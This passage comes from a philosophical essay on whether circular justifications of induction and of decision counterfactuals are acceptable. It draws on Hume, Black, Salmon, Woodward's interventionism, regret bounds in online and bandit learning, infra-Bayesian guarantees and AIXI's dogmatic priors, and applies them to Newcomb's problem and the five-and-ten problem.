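Leong never claimed to have avoided the circularity. He argued that people accept a similar circularity when they reason from past experience, and that circular reasoning may be no worse than stopping at a claim with no justification.

The circularity problem in induction goes back to David Hume, who asked in 1739 why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (Huber 2017) presents a modern version of his argument. In outline, any justification of induction must be either deductive or inductive. Deduction alone cannot justify induction, because we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow. To justify induction inductively, we would argue that it will keep working because it has worked so far, but that argument already relies on induction.

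Some philosophers answer by distinguishing two kinds of circular argument. A premise-circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises. A reader of Leong's essay gave the example "you owe me £1,000 because you owe me £1,000", which nobody would accept as a reason to pay. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable, without taking that conclusion as a premise.

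In the 1950s, the philosopher Max Black defended induction with a rule-circular argument. His rule lets us go from "most A's examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B" to "the next A will probably be B". We can apply the rule to itself by letting A be "a use of this rule with true premises" and B be "successful". Most such uses have been successful, so the next one probably will be too. Black held that the argument was not circular in any damaging sense, since we can check the record of past uses without first knowing whether the next one will succeed. He thought it could strengthen our confidence in the rule.

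Peter Achinstein replied in 1962 that anyone who relies on this argument must assume that the rule is a good one. Plainly bad rules can support themselves in the same way. One example is the rule "all F are G; some H are G; so all F are H", which would prove that all cats are dogs, since all cats are animals and some dogs are animals. All arguments that use this rule have a premise beginning with "all", and some valid arguments have one too. From these true premises, the rule yields the conclusion that all arguments that use it are valid.

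Wesley Salmon's example is better known. Counter-induction is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. It has a terrible record, and its defender can cite this in its favour:

- *Induction:* most past uses of induction succeeded, so the next will probably succeed.
- *Counter-induction:* most past uses of counter-induction failed, so the next will probably succeed.

Each argument has a true premise and obeys its own rule. If self-support were enough to justify induction, it would justify counter-induction as well.

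Justifying deduction is also circular, as Susan Haack argued in the 1970s, because anyone who defends its rules by argument will use them. Huber discusses this parallel and proposes that we can justify induction deductively relative to one end, and deduction inductively relative to another. Each method's justification then rests on something outside it, but we have to name an end. For counterfactuals, the obvious end is to do well, and Ruth and Omar disagree about what that means.

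(Defenders of induction can also turn to mathematical results about learning, such as those that Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, discusses under the name of meta-induction.)

### Coherence does not exclude counter-induction

A subjectivist might hope that counter-induction would break some coherence constraint. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, the essay on which Leong based his defence, shows how little the constraints settle. Suppose you have drawn nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If you think the urn-maker picked each possible proportion of red with equal probability, the chance that the next ball is red is

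(3 + 1) / (9 + 2) = 4/11.

If you think the urn began with ten red balls and ten white, then seven of the eleven that remain are red, and the chance is 7/11. On this second view, each white ball drawn makes another less likely. Both answers follow from their starting beliefs.

The comments below the essay contain an exact rule for a mind that always expects the opposite of what it has seen. After *r* red balls and *w* white ones, it gives the next ball a chance of (*w* + 1) / (*r* + *w* + 2) of being red. One commenter tested the rule on short sequences:

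- white, red, white: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6
- white, white, red: 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/8

The ordinary rule gives 1/12 to both. The order of the balls therefore matters under the opposite rule, and anyone who insisted that order is irrelevant would have to reject that rule. But probability theory doesn't require anyone to treat order as irrelevant. The opposite rule assigns one definite probability to each possible next ball, so a bookie has no inconsistency to exploit, and counter-induction can be as coherent as the pessimist who never crosses the bridge.

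### Using a mind to examine itself

Yudkowsky imagines asking such minds why they keep using a method that never works. They reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" He does not think any argument could convert them, just as none could convert a rock. He recommends continuing to question every principle, including induction, with the best reasoning one has at the time, rather than declaring that some assumption needs no further examination. If a principle seems bad by one's own judgment, one should change it and then reexamine everything using the improved version.

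This does not justify every circular argument. Suppose a sheet of paper reads, "Everything on this sheet is true. A helium atom weighs 20 grams." There is no plausible story of how anyone could have learned the weight of an atom by trusting such a sheet, because its text would be the same whatever atoms weighed. We can tell such a story about brains, because they evolved in a fairly regular world where any that expected the opposite of what usually happened would quickly have died out.

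One commenter reported that Demski had found a distinction in this essay between using a principle and mentioning it. One may *use* induction to support the sentence "induction works", but may not cite that sentence in support of itself. This is close to the difference between rule-circularity and premise-circularity. The commenter admitted that the distinction still gives no clear test for telling a good circle from a bad one. Another commenter objected, as Achinstein did, that induction cannot support the sentence "induction works" unless that sentence already has a justification. A critic of Leong's essay added that there are infinitely many circular arguments and that people rightly reject most of them.

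Leong's circle contains both kinds of circularity. People who use counterfactual reasoning to conclude that it is worth considering alternatives are using a general method to support itself, as Black did with induction. But Ruth's argument for two-boxing has "the box would have been the same" as a premise, which Omar denies. Her argument is premise-circular, and so is his. The comparison with induction therefore justifies at most the habit of asking "what would happen if?", not any particular answer.

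### Warnings that never come

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay wondered what would happen to a counter-inductive gambler, Jim, at a roulette wheel rigged so that he always wins. Jim's method keeps working, so by his own principle he should expect it to stop working, which means that his rule supports itself only as long as it fails.

Experience can therefore count against both induction and counter-induction, but people who rely on induction get a warning if it starts to fail, while Jim gets one only if his method starts to succeed, when he does not need it. This difference between the two circles will not persuade Jim, but anyone can see it without first taking a side, and it favours induction.

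The robot that takes the five-dollar bill gets neither kind of warning, because its belief that the ten is worthless keeps it from ever testing the ten. The sun rises or fails to rise whatever anyone expects, and Jim's bets win or lose whatever he believes about his method, so a bad inductive habit can be detected from its bad predictions. The comparison with induction fails, to the robot's disadvantage, because an agent can have a bad decision counterfactual even when all its predictions come true.

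Taylor connected the two subjects by telling Leong that theories only really disagree if they disagree about some possible situation. If one theory says that all swans are white and another says that there are black swans in a certain lake, we can decide between them by looking in the lake. Leong took this as further evidence that counterfactuals are fundamental, since even scientists need them to choose their experiments. He may be right, but the scientists can go to the lake, and their counterfactual becomes an ordinary prediction once they set out.

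### Verdicts against the starting point

Circular reasoning is less worrying if it can lead people to revise the beliefs they started with. Yudkowsky points out that people who lose their religious faith notice, while they still believe, that their prayers go unanswered. It is better to judge Leong's defence by whether counterfactual reasoning can similarly lead us to reject its own starting assumptions than by its circularity alone.

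*Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* discusses what looks like a case of this, Casper's example of a designer who follows CDT but installs FDT in an agent. If a predictor is going to read the agent's program, the designer's choice of program causes the prediction. A one-boxing program is therefore worth more to the designer, and CDT recommends against installing CDT. Leong's claim that agents nearly always approve of those who share their starting point therefore also needs correcting.

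But the designer has changed its mind about programs without changing its mind about any counterfactual. It still believes that the content of a box cannot depend on a later choice. If the predictor made its copy last week, the designer will want a program that two-boxes against that predictor, as Soares and Fallenstein's self-rewriting agent did. The reasoning leads the designer away from CDT but stops well short of FDT. To accept FDT, the designer would have to decide that the date of the copy doesn't matter, but its own counterfactuals imply that it matters a great deal.

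Reflective equilibrium allows for such a decision. One designer could find it so odd to treat the two predictors differently that giving up the causal principle seemed better. Another could be more certain of the principle and accept the oddness. Both would end up with beliefs that fit together. Yudkowsky has warned against reading too much into such a fit, since five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will an imaginary map and four copies of it. Leong recognized the difficulty, since he thought people can assess ways of handling a circle only from inside some framework, so the same circularity arises one level up.

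Demski's Dutch book comes closer to avoiding the circularity, because the CDT agent that buys a contract and then sells it at a loss can recognize a bad deal without adopting anyone else's counterfactuals. Similarly, in the repeated Newcomb's problem with refunded bets, the physical hypothesis loses money in the agent's own market round after round. But neither argument applies to an agent that is certain it will two-box, so that agent's circular reasoning can continue indefinitely without being challenged.

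### Circles in the theory of causation

Leong's other claim, that people cannot understand counterfactuals from outside, resembles an old complaint about causation. According to manipulability theories, C causes E if changing C is a way of changing E. Scientists and statisticians tend to find this natural, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* reports that philosophers long dismissed it as circular, because changing something means causing it to change.

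In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to break this circle. They proposed that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but moving the needle yourself doesn't bring one about, so the barometer does not cause the storm. They answered the objection that "bringing about" is already a causal notion by arguing that we learn it from experience. Everyone, from an early age, does one thing and thereby achieves another, and a person can experience this before having any concept of a cause, much as people can learn what red is by being shown red things.

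The account has trouble with causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Menzies and Price answered that the plates resemble models that seismologists manipulate. But small models often mislead, because processes that hardly matter in a laboratory can dominate at the scale of a continent. A model is a good guide only if the same causes operate in it, so the resemblance that Menzies and Price need is itself causal. Free action is also not enough to establish causation. If an experimenter watches the air pressure and freely sets a barometer's needle to match it, the needle will still predict storms without causing them.

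Decision counterfactuals have a similar problem. A robot that always takes the five has plenty of experience of bringing about "I have $5", but none of bringing about anything by taking the ten. To extend its experience to the ten, it must judge that taking the ten would be relevantly similar, which is itself a judgment about what would happen. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing would seem to cause the money to be there, by the 1993 definition, if the match between choice and box still holds when the choice is free, but not otherwise. One would have to know whether it holds, and the experience of choosing feels the same in both cases.

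James Woodward, in a book of 2003, gave up trying to escape. He defines causation through interventions and defines interventions in causal terms. In a drug trial where a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the toss counts as an intervention if it meets four conditions:

1. The toss alone determines who takes the drug.
2. The toss does not affect recovery except through the drug. (If patients recover because they know they are being treated, this condition fails.)
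3. Nothing that affects recovery by another route also influences the toss.
4. The toss leaves the other causes of recovery as they were.

All four conditions refer to causes, so nobody could use them to explain causation to someone who lacked the concept. But none of them concerns whether the drug works, so researchers can check them, compare the two groups, and learn a causal fact they did not assume. The encyclopedia gives this as one reason why the circle is not vicious. Another is that the theory can conflict with its rivals, which an empty definition could not do. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, Woodward's theory counts the failure as a cause because watering would have changed the result, but theories that require a physical process to run from cause to effect do not.

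Ordinary decisions often share both of these advantages. A robot that chooses between the bills by flipping a coin can learn that taking the ten brings $10 without having assumed it. All it needs to know beforehand is that the coin affects its wallet only through the choice of bill, and it can learn that kind of thing from other experiments. Leong's circle is harmless here, and it is no objection to subjectivism that the robot needed some counterfactuals to get started.

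In Newcomb's problem, a coin toss meets the four conditions only if the predictor can't foresee it, and the results then favour two-boxing. A toss that the predictor can foresee affects the content of the big box by a route that does not pass through the robot's action. This violates the second condition, so an interventionist will discard the result. An evidential decision theorist will say it is the only result that matters, because one-boxers get rich through the prediction. Despite the circularity in Woodward's account, an intervention could show whether the drug worked, because the definition of an intervention left that open. But the definition already excludes the route through the prediction, and the two sides disagree about whether an agent should count that route.

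It also matters who intervenes. The first condition requires that something other than the usual causes fix the action, so for a program with fixed code, a coin or a hand must override what the code would do. Some interventionists add that the intervention must have a coherent description, even if nobody could perform it. "The robot's arm picks up the ten" meets this requirement, but "this program returns 10 on an input for which it returns 5" does not. An outside engineer can therefore learn what follows when the arm moves differently, but the logical counterfactual that FDT requires is still undefined.

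Luke Glynn has proposed removing the circularity by returning to Lewis's possible worlds, where a small miracle makes the "if" part of each counterfactual true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* doubts that this reproduces Woodward's judgments. A miracle could move the robot's arm, as the engineer's hand could, but neither could change what a fixed function returns.

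Michael Strevens's objection to Woodward bears on subjectivism more directly. As *Interventionism Defended* explains, he argues that Woodward's theory makes causal facts relative to an individual's perspective. Woodward replies, roughly, that anything that is a cause relative to some perspective is a cause without qualification. Someone who uses a cruder description of the world may overlook a cause that someone else picks out, but the two do not contradict each other.

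Subjectivists cannot use this reply. If one agent believes that taking the $10 bill would bring $10 and another believes that it would bring nothing, they disagree about the same bill. The second agent has not overlooked a detail that the first noticed. A theory that counted both beliefs as true would give neither agent a reason to prefer one bill to the other.

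## What guarantees of good decisions remain

A theorist who can't say which agent is wrong about the ten-dollar bill might still prove a limit on how much the mistaken one will lose. Demski hopes for such results, and in *CDT=EDT=UDT* he treats them as a relaxed form of the Dutch book. Learning theorists allow some sure losses but require that nobody can take too much from the agent. They usually measure the loss by regret, the gap between what a learner earned and what some comparison strategy would have earned.

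Regret is a counterfactual quantity because its definition includes the words "would have earned". This isn't a problem for someone who only makes predictions, and the comparison with induction is strongest in that case.

### Combining forecasters

Suppose that N forecasters each announce a chance of rain every day, and that a learner who knows nothing about the weather has to announce one too. Everyone then receives a loss between 0 and 1, equal to the distance between the announcement and the result (1 for rain, 0 for none). The learner can proceed as follows:

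1. Give all the forecasters equal weight.
2. Announce the weighted average of their forecasts.
3. When the result is in, multiply each forecaster's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number that sets how quickly the learner shifts its trust.
4. Go back to step 2.

After T days, with the best choice of η, the learner's regret compared with the best single forecaster satisfies

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

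For 1,000 days and two forecasters, the limit is √(1,000 × 0.693 / 2), or about 18.6 points in total. The learner therefore loses at most 0.02 points a day more, on average, than the better forecaster. Over a million days, this average limit falls below 0.001 points a day.

The proof relies on the forecasters' total weight, which shrinks quickly while the learner does badly. This total can never fall below the best forecaster's weight, so the learner can't do much worse than that forecaster. The proof doesn't depend on the weather being regular, so this limit holds even if an enemy picks the weather after hearing the forecasts.

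The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses results like this to defend induction without circular reasoning. He calls the learner's method meta-induction, because it applies induction to the track records of prediction methods. He first argues mathematically that, in the long run, meta-induction predicts at least as well as the best of any finite set of methods whose predictions the learner can see. This holds in every possible world, including those where the future doesn't resemble the past. He then points out that ordinary induction has so far done better than counter-induction and other rivals, so someone who uses meta-induction should at present rely on ordinary induction.

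The first step uses only deduction, so Schurz, unlike Max Black, doesn't use a rule to justify itself. If counter-induction began to succeed, as it does for Jim at his rigged roulette wheel, the weights would shift towards it. Schurz doesn't promise success, since a learner with two useless forecasters will also predict badly. He shows only that one can't do much better with the available methods, which is all most people would ask of a reply to Hume.

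A subjectivist would like to say the same about decision counterfactuals. But the learner could calculate its regret only because it saw how well the forecasters it distrusted had done, and the comparison was fair because rain doesn't depend on the forecasts. An agent that acts on the world may have neither advantage.

### Seeing only one payoff

Arora, Dekel and Tewari study a learner that observes only the loss from the action it took in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). Such problems are called bandit problems, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler who pulls one arm doesn't find out what another would have paid.

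Learning is slower with limited feedback, but still possible. A standard algorithm called EXP3 chooses actions at random, favouring those that have done well. When it takes an unlikely action, it gives the result extra weight to make up for the times it took something else. Its regret over *T* rounds with *k* actions is at most √(7*Tk* ln *k*), which is about 99 for two actions and 1,000 rounds.

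That is enough to get a robot to take the ten-dollar bill. If we scale the losses so that the ten costs 0 and the five costs 0.5, a robot that always takes the five has a regret of 500. To stay below 99, it must take the ten in at least 800 of the 1,000 rounds on average. EXP3 does this without a theory of counterfactuals, but its extra weighting is correct only if the amounts on the table don't depend on how the random choice turns out.

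Arora and colleagues are more concerned about environments that react to what the learner has done. Let *f*ₜ be the loss in round *t*, which may depend on all the actions *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ so far, and let *y* be some fixed alternative. There are then two ways to calculate regret:

- standard regret: the sum of *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) − *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*)
- policy regret: the sum of *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) − *f*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*)

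Standard regret compares the learner with someone who secretly plays *y* while the environment keeps reacting to the learner's real actions, a position nobody could be in. Arora and colleagues add that a learner can keep this regret low by making its alternatives look bad. If some action makes every action lose a full point in the next round, the learner can repeat it forever, do as badly as possible, and have almost no regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also concludes that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts to the learner.

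Policy regret instead compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost if it had played a fixed action from the start and the environment had reacted to that. This is a more sensible comparison, but Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every environment that remembers its whole history. Let *y* be an action that the learner has some chance *p* of taking first. In the environment they construct, the loss is 0 in the first round, and in every later round it is 1 if the learner began with *y* and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected total loss over T rounds is about *p*T, whereas starting with another action would have led to no loss. With two actions, one of them has at least an even chance of coming first, so the learner's expected loss over 1,000 rounds can be about 500. Its standard regret is zero, because after the first round all actions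 have the same loss.

The first action in this example is a trap, meaning that taking it once permanently ruins the learner's performance. Skill would not have helped, because the learner had to try some action first and had no evidence about which to choose.

An environment is less dangerous if it responds only to the last *m* rounds. The learner can then divide its time into batches, repeat one action throughout each batch, and learn from each batch's average loss. With EXP3, two actions and a memory of one round, batches of five keep policy regret below about 425 in 1,000 rounds. That is a weak guarantee, but over a million rounds, batches of 50 keep regret below about 42,000, or 4% of the worst possible loss.

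### Two measures of regret in Newcomb's problem

We can apply both measures to 1,000 rounds of Demski's repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. An agent that always one-boxes finds the big box full every time and earns $10,000. If the contents of the boxes are held fixed, taking both would have earned $11 a round instead of $10, so the agent's regret is $1,000. But an agent that always took both would have found the big box empty every time and earned only $1,000, so the one-boxer has no regret relative to that policy.

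| Agent | Earns | Regret with the boxes held fixed | Regret compared with the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | $10,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Always two-boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $9,000 |

An agent can score perfectly on either measure and badly on the other. Holding the boxes fixed means assuming the physical hypothesis, and letting their contents follow the policy means assuming the logical one. To prove that an agent's counterfactuals lead to good decisions, a theorist must therefore settle the disputed counterfactual before stating the theorem.

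Oesterheld and colleagues give a version in which the conflict is a matter of degree. Let *p* be the probability that the agent one-boxes. One-boxing pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and two-boxing pays *p*/4 more than that. The agent's average reward and its regret with the payoffs held fixed are

- reward: 1/4 + *p*/2 + *p*(1 − *p*)/4
- regret: *p*²/4

In this version of Newcomb's problem, an agent's reward and regret both rise with *p*, its probability of one-boxing. A committed one-boxer earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, whereas a committed two-boxer earns 0.25 and has no regret. An agent that minimizes its regret therefore also minimizes its reward. Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require this, though they acknowledge that decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem.

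A defender of CDT can accept much of this. Like Casper's designer, they will want a learner that no predictor has studied yet to have low policy regret. The dispute is about an agent already facing the boxes.

The length of a learner's batches can also decide what it learns. Suppose the predictor simply expects the agent to repeat its last choice. In any single round, two-boxing pays $1 more than one-boxing, so a learner that scores rounds separately will favour it. With batches of five, the totals are:

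- after a batch of one-boxing: $50 for one-boxing again, $15 for switching
- after a batch of two-boxing: $40 for switching, $5 for two-boxing again

One-boxing now leads by $35 in both cases. The same thing happens with a predictor that knows the learner's program but can't foresee its random draws, because the predictor can tell from the first round of a batch what the learner will do in the other four. The designer's choice of batch length determines whether the learner compares single actions or something closer to policies.

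### Assumptions a theorem would need

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* lists the assumptions Demski expects a learning theorem for the permissive theory to make. The environment must contain no traps. The agent must get enough feedback about its utility, most simply a reward after each action, with later rewards counting for less. Newcomb-like problems must not arise. The theorem may also have to assume that one of the agent's initial hypotheses is true.

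Demski describes a weak and a strong way to deal with traps. The weak way is to assume that the agent is almost certain there are no traps, and that it is right. The strong way is to assume nothing about the agent's beliefs and prove that, if it cares enough about the future, only fear of traps could stop it from exploring enough. A commenter who works on infra-Bayesianism thought it fairly clear that something like the absence of traps was enough for learning. For example, if the agent's experience is divided into episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next, it can try out its hypotheses as a gambler tries different slot machines.

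The weak assumption builds a lot into the agent's starting beliefs. An agent that is almost certain there are no traps has an opinion about every action it has never tried, without evidence for any of them. In the environment that Arora and colleagues construct, this confidence wouldn't protect the learner from a bad first move. The strong version is more informative, but it doesn't change what a timid agent does, so the pessimist still wouldn't cross the troll's bridge.

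The assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true is also hard to satisfy, because the world is much larger than any agent's model of it. A Bayesian agent with only false hypotheses may keep switching between them as evidence comes in, and so follow incompatible strategies. Demski suspects that a logical inductor can do better, because its traders can profit from a partial regularity without modelling the rest of the world.

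Demski illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can foresee the agent's decisions but not the outcome of a random device. The agent's best option is to let the device pick each move with probability one third. A trader could bet that no option will do better than this on average. If the trader loses money, some other option must be doing better, so the agent is beating its opponent. If the trader makes money, the agent learns to use the device. Either way, the agent does at least as well as it would by using the device. He calls this a possible proof. It would still have to deal with an opponent who loses on purpose for a while to mislead the agent.

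Demski hopes for a theorem about the restrictive theory that doesn't exclude Newcomb-like problems. Nobody appears to have proved one, so the existing guarantees come from related theories.

### Guarantees against the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't describe their whole environment. Its hypotheses can leave parts of the environment unspecified. A household robot might have good probabilities for how a cup will move when pushed, but only a range of possibilities for what the people in the house will do, especially since they may react to what the robot did earlier.

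Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove guarantees for agents of this kind. A hypothesis M assigns to each action a set of probability distributions over what the agent may observe. The environment can pick any distribution from the set in each round, and can use everything that has happened so far to do it. The value of an action according to M is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. Regret is then

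T × (the value of the best action according to M) − (the expected total reward).

Suppose the robot has two levers, and a true hypothesis implies that the left one pays at least $4 and the right one at least $2. A robot that earns $4 a round has no regret by this hypothesis, even if the right lever would have paid $9. But if the robot also considers a second true hypothesis, that the right lever pays at least $8, it must learn to earn about $8. In general, the robot must do roughly as well as the most favourable of its true hypotheses implies it can.

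In one standard setting, with T episodes of H steps each, S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows no faster than H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore goes to zero as T grows. For large T, this improves on an earlier bound of about H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could do as well. They measure the agent's regret against a guaranteed minimum because, in some of these environments, its regret against the best action must grow exponentially with episode length.

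This gives the robot with the two bills a real guarantee. If the ten always pays $10 and this is one of the robot's hypotheses, the robot can't take the five forever, whatever it believed at first. The guarantee also holds when the environment reacts to the robot's past actions, a setting in which every learner failed to keep its policy regret low.

It does so partly by requiring less of the agent. A hypothesis counts as true only if it is right about every action after every possible history, including histories in which the agent has already fallen into a trap. If some first move makes every later reward zero, no true hypothesis can imply a reward above zero, so the agent meets the guarantee however badly it does.

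Requiring a hypothesis to be right about every action also brings back the disputed counterfactual. An agent might always two-box and earn $1 a round. If one-boxing would have earned $10, a true hypothesis promises $10, and the agent falls $9,000 short over 1,000 rounds. If one-boxing would have earned nothing, no true hypothesis promises more than $1, and the agent meets the theorem's requirement.

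*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for problems in which no action changes the agent's later situation. The agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learners in an environment where it had no basis for assigning probabilities to some possibilities. It also found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem, which the classical decision theories it was compared with did not. The paper defines regret by comparison with the best policy, so the strategy that earns the most is optimal by definition, whereas a follower of CDT would use the other column of the table.

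An infra-Bayesian agent also keeps taking account of what would have happened on branches that did not occur, using values that its hypotheses supply. Suppose a hypothesis gives a coin an even chance of heads, and the agent's plan earns 6 after heads and 4 after tails. The plan is worth 5 before the toss. When the coin lands heads, an ordinary Bayesian agent drops the tails branch and values the plan at 6. An infra-Bayesian agent first adds half of the 6 to the 2 that the tails branch contributed, which again makes 5, and then rescales all its hypotheses together. This makes no difference to its choices if it has only one hypothesis, but if it has several, the retained amounts can change which one counts as the worst case, and they keep the agent from abandoning a plan that it had good reason to adopt before the toss.

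### Agents that test promises

The theory of bounded inductive rationality doesn't assign any reward to options the agent doesn't take. Its agents must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than they expect to earn. If the results are bad, they can keep rejecting the hypothesis, but they can't stop testing it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if such an agent can efficiently identify an option that yields a reward of at least L whenever the agent chooses it, then the agent's average reward in the long run is at least L.

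A claim about what an option yields "whenever the agent chooses it" is trivially true if the agent never chooses that option. In the five-and-ten problem, the proof-based agent kept such a conditional trivially true by refusing to take the ten. The agent here can't do the same with "whenever it takes the ten, it gets a million dollars", because testing that promise means taking the ten.

Oesterheld and colleagues also construct such agents with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its savings. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so none stays poor forever, but the total paid out each round shrinks towards zero. With one of the allowance schemes they suggest, and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's estimates can exceed its earnings by at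 most about 12 in total over the first 1,000 rounds. They prove no similar limit on how long the agent takes to recognize a good hypothesis.

The agents can also handle logical uncertainty. Suppose an agent must choose between a fixed payment and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1. An ideal Bayesian would calculate the digit. An agent that can't predict such digits learns to take the bet when the payment is below 1/2 and to take the payment when it is above 1/2.

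When two of these agents play a game repeatedly, each is guaranteed at least the amount it could secure with a fixed action against the worst opponent. They may cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. But they can also settle close to any other outcome that gives both more than their secure amount. The criterion therefore guarantees a minimum, and how much the agents get above it depends largely on how they are built.

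The agents avoid decision counterfactuals, but they have to test promises instead. If some hypothesis keeps promising a high reward for pressing Demski's button that destroys the world, the agent will eventually press it. This wouldn't be a failure under the criterion, which covers only the present reward and compares the agent with the options it has left. Demski's more cautious agent might leave the button alone, but it might also never test the ten.

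### Optimality relative to one's own beliefs

The reader who objected that any subjective method is optimal by its own starting beliefs also doubted that an independent test would help. If a method fails the test, the subjectivist can say that passing wasn't worthwhile according to those same beliefs. The reader concluded that "your bottom line is written", so a favourable theorem shouldn't raise anyone's confidence.

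The history of AIXI supports this suspicion. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a model of a perfectly intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Description length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that this choice hardly matters for prediction, because switching machines changes the number of errors on any computable sequence by at most a constant, but shows that nothing similar holds for action.

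"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic prior" from any computable policy, such as "always take the five". The prior gives a weight of 1/(1 + ε) to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. AIXI's usual mixture of environments gets the remaining ε/(1 + ε). If rewards are scaled so that the five is worth 0.5 and the ten 1, and ε is 0.4, the first environment has a weight of about 71%. Taking the ten is then worth at most 0.29, even if every other environment gives the full reward of 1 for it. Taking the five is worth at least 0.36, so AIXI takes the five.

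While AIXI follows the policy, the threatening environment makes the same predictions as the usual mixture, so no observation can reduce its weight. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes perfectly but never learns what the ten is worth. It would abandon the policy only if it expected to earn less than about ε from it. In a task that gives a point for each correctly guessed bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI guess only a third of the bits correctly, while tossing a coin would get half.

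This prior is as legitimate as any other under the theory's rules, and AIXI is optimal relative to it. Leike and Hutter also examine a standard that doesn't depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but so does every other policy, because for any two policies, some environment rewards one forever from the moment they diverge and never rewards the other again. They conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or subjective.

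Adding exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends a method in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. But Leike and Hutter warn that one well-known exploring agent must take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The standard this agent meets is one that an agent can also meet by falling into a trap, because no agent could do better from there.

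Demski blamed badly chosen theorems, including AIXI's, which he called "hardly any guarantee at all" about the reward AIXI would earn. But he pointed out that Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI relies on, has a better guarantee because it never does much worse than any computable predictor. For action, he gave the example of infra-Bayesianism, where an agent eventually earns at least as much as any true partial hypothesis implies it can.

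He is right that these results differ in kind from AIXI's. They hold in every environment that fits one of the hypotheses, whether or not the agent thought that hypothesis likely. Even if a learner in the forecasting problem began by giving the better forecaster only one millionth of the total weight, its regret over 1,000 days would be at most about 83 with a suitable η. No such limit applies to AIXI, which can lose the difference between the two bills every day if its prior is dogmatic.

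The reader also made a point that Demski's examples don't answer. Subjective methods also differ in which possibilities they recognize, and an optimality theorem doesn't protect against a mistake in that choice. An infra-Bayesian agent that never considers the hypothesis that taking the $10 bill pays $10 can take the $5 bill forever and still meet its guarantee. A designer can fix this by adding the hypothesis, since everyone knows what the bill is worth. But when nobody has tried an action and it might be a trap, the designer has to decide which hypotheses to include without knowing what the action would do.
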